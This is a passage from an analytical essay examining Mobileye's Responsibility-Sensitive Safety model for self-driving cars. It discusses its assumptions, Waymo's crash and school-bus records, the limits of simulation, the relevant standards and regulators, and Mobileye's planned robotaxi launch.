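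Supporters of RSS can reply that no driver can protect everyone from everything, and that road safety depends on each person behaving within certain limits. This is a good reply for the person who runs out 10 metres ahead, but not for the one 40 metres away. At 10 metres the same car cannot stop in time, and it would be strange to call it unsafe for that reason.

A company could strengthen its case by listing what it assumes about pedestrians and reporting how often people break those assumptions on the roads where its cars drive. If children often run out near a school, the car should assume so and slow down there. The narrow operating domains that Koopman and colleagues propose would allow this without slowing the car everywhere else. US accident investigators have opened an inquiry into a Waymo car that struck a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries.

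### Situations nobody modelled

A proof covers only the situations included in its model, and new things keep appearing on roads. A sensing system can learn how inaccurate its measurements of familiar objects are. Recognising that an object is unfamiliar is harder, because the system compares it with features learned from past data, and nobody can guarantee that those features will distinguish new objects from familiar ones.

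Suppose a car mistakes a new kind of electric scooter for a pedestrian. If the car uses Mobileye's example limit of 2 m/s² for a pedestrian's acceleration and the scooter can accelerate faster, the safe distance it calculates will be too short. The rider may get hurt even though the theorem is still true, so in this sense nobody can prove a car safe in an open world.

It seems best to claim only that the car's decisions are safe under a stated list of assumptions. The list is useful because engineers can test each assumption, and they make progress whenever they can remove one or replace it with a weaker one. But a passenger who hears "provably safe" without hearing the assumptions gains little from this limited claim.

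Some gaps involve situations more ordinary than a new vehicle. In Atlanta and Austin, Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses with red lights flashing and stop arms out. Waymo issued a software recall in December 2025 and reported no collisions. In November 2026, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 vehicles. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* adds that most of the reported incidents happened after the date on which Waymo said the corrected software was fully in place.

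These incidents do not appear in crash statistics, because the cars hit nobody. The RSS distances might not reveal them either. A car passing a stopped bus can be at a safe distance from everyone it can see, and the rule for hidden pedestrians might only make it slow down, while traffic law requires it to stop.

The recall query also shows why a safety argument must cover the work done after launch. Somebody has to look for near misses, find their causes, change the software and check that the change worked. If the company cuts the staff who do this, its cars may become less safe even though their code stays the same.

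### Blameless crashes

A car that is never responsible for a crash under RSS could still crash often. If its sensors frequently detect objects that aren't there and it brakes for them, but no harder than the assumed maximum, other drivers will keep running into it, and they will be responsible under the distance rules.

Waymo's record suggests that such crashes account for much of the remaining harm. By Waymo's count, injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96 per cent below the human benchmark, with 15 crashes against an expected 404. Rear-end injury crashes were only 48 per cent below it, with 88 against an expected 169, and they now make up nearly half of all Waymo's injury crashes. These figures include crashes regardless of who was at fault. In the earlier sample that Teoh and colleagues studied, the Waymo car was in front in 13 of 15 two-vehicle rear-end crashes. If that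 still holds, a count of only the crashes that Waymo's cars caused would leave out most of these rear-end injury crashes.

In *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, Hasuo gives the main argument for judging cars by responsibility. Car makers do not know where their liability for an automated car ends, and the risk of unexpected claims could stop them from selling one. If a car is not held responsible for a crash as long as it follows the agreed principles, makers know what they have to do. This would also help courts and insurers, but it settles who pays for a crash and does not reduce the number of crashes. Mobileye has an interest in where liability ends, because the rules would limit liability for the systems it sells.

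A crash that someone else causes can still end an autonomous vehicle programme. In 2023, another vehicle hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a car run by Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, and the Cruise car then dragged the person along the road. According to Teoh and colleagues, this crash and a 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down both programmes. An assurance case should therefore report the total number of crashes as well as the number the car caused. A large difference would be a reason to examine how the car's behaviour affects other drivers.

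### Doubts about simulation

Researchers now use RSS to select simulated tests, although Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, who proposed it, were sceptical of simulation. They argue that simulation is no easy substitute for 30 billion miles of road testing, because checking whether the simulator matches reality is as hard as checking the driving policy itself.

In their example, engineers have shown that a simulator predicts one policy's accident rate to within one in a billion. They then install a new policy which, with a probability of one in a hundred million, does something odd that confuses human drivers and causes an accident. The old policy never did this, so the simulator may not model the drivers' confusion. It could be perfectly accurate for the old policy and still miss an accident rate ten times its supposed margin of error for the new one.

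They also doubt that a car that passes a list of scenarios will pass similar ones. Engineers may tune the system to the list, much as a machine-learning model can memorise its training examples. Even without such tuning, they consider arguments that generalise from one scenario to another "weak at best".

Both objections are to the claim that a car is safe because it did well in simulation. They apply less to using simulation to find faults. If a simulated car crashes when prompt braking would have prevented the crash, engineers have found a weakness, provided that real drivers could behave like the adversarial vehicle. The engineers can fix it without knowing how often the situation occurs. This is the best use for ScenePilot's feasibility score, but it depends on the score correctly identifying which crashes were avoidable.

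The low collision rates that Ruan and colleagues found after retraining depend on the kind of generalisation between similar scenarios that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues distrust.

Filtering with RSS creates another problem if the car's planner also uses RSS. Suppose both are based on the assumption that a leader never brakes harder than 8 m/s². A fault-based filter will then classify any crash in which the leader brakes at 12 m/s² as the leader's fault and discard it. But in the earlier example at 25 m/s, the follower could have avoided that crash by braking at 4.7 m/s² instead of 4 m/s². The filter would remove exactly the tests in which the planner's assumptions fail, which the proof does not cover.

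Testers can reduce this problem by using different parameter values for the filter or a different reference, such as a replay with another driver. They can also keep the rejected crashes in a separate group. If that group is large, engineers should ask whether the situations in it happen on real roads before ignoring them.

### What standards and regulators ask for

In 2018, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wrote that the car industry had a standard for functional safety, ISO 26262, but none for the nominal safety of a self-driving car's decisions. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise without any fault, for example when low sun misleads a camera. It requires the maker to look for such weaknesses, reduce them and show that the remaining risk is acceptable, but does not prescribe a particular model of safe driving.

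IEEE 2846 is the standard closest to RSS. Hasuo notes that people often advocate RSS in standards work, and mentions the work on IEEE 2846 in particular. But the standard covers only the assumptions behind a safety model, so a company can meet it without using Mobileye's formulas.

Governments have generally set the level of performance required and let manufacturers choose how to reach it. UN Regulation 157 compares an automated car with the regulation's own model of a competent driver. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses careful and competent human drivers as its benchmark. The European Union's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles combine tests with an audit of how the manufacturer manages safety. In the United States, NHTSA orders companies to report crashes and can act against defects, as it did over the school buses. None of these rules requires RSS. Its clearest official use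 is in the Chinese industry standard, which Mobileye says builds on RSS definitions.

In the United States, companies have to report crashes but not mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate a crash rate for a company that keeps its mileage private. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, says the data are not good enough to continuously monitor a large-scale expansion. Teoh and colleagues want companies to report mileage by month and place, and to separate driverless miles from supervised ones.

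Regulators could make a similar demand based on RSS, without adopting the whole model, by asking every maker to state the response time and braking rates it assumes for its own cars and for others. Unlike a crash rate, these figures are available before the cars carry any passengers.

### Mobileye's own robotaxis

Mobileye will soon have to make this case for its own robotaxi service. It previously supplied self-driving systems to other companies, but in June 2026 it announced plans to launch a robotaxi business in a large US city in 2027 (Mobileye, 2026). It plans to start with about 100 vehicles without human drivers and, if that goes well, aims for about 17,000 over the following five years.

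The announcement refers only to "robust safety frameworks". Mobileye's *MaaS and robotaxis at scale* (2026), published nine days later, names two. One is RSS, which Mobileye describes as a common language for industry and regulators to discuss safe driving. The other is Primary-Guardian-Fallback, in which an independent "Guardian" layer checks every driving decision. Hasuo recommends a similar arrangement, in which a simple, trusted component supervises a complex one. The protection depends on how independent the Guardian is. If it receives the same faulty information about the road as the rest of the system, it may approve the same bad decision.

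A new fleet of 100 cars has almost no crash record. If each car drives 50,000 miles a year, the fleet will cover 5 million miles annually. At the human crash rates in the IIHS study, it would have about seven injury crashes a year and one fatal crash every nine years. One year of driving might therefore show whether the cars injure far fewer people than human drivers do, but not whether they kill fewer. At the same mileage per car, even 17,000 cars would need 35 years to drive 30 billion miles.

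Until it has such a record, Mobileye has to rely on evidence from before the launch, and RSS is more useful to a newcomer than to a company whose vehicles have driven hundreds of millions of miles. Mobileye has promised further technical details at an investors' meeting planned for late 2026. The parameter values would be among the most useful details to publish, because the following distances that RSS requires depend heavily on them.
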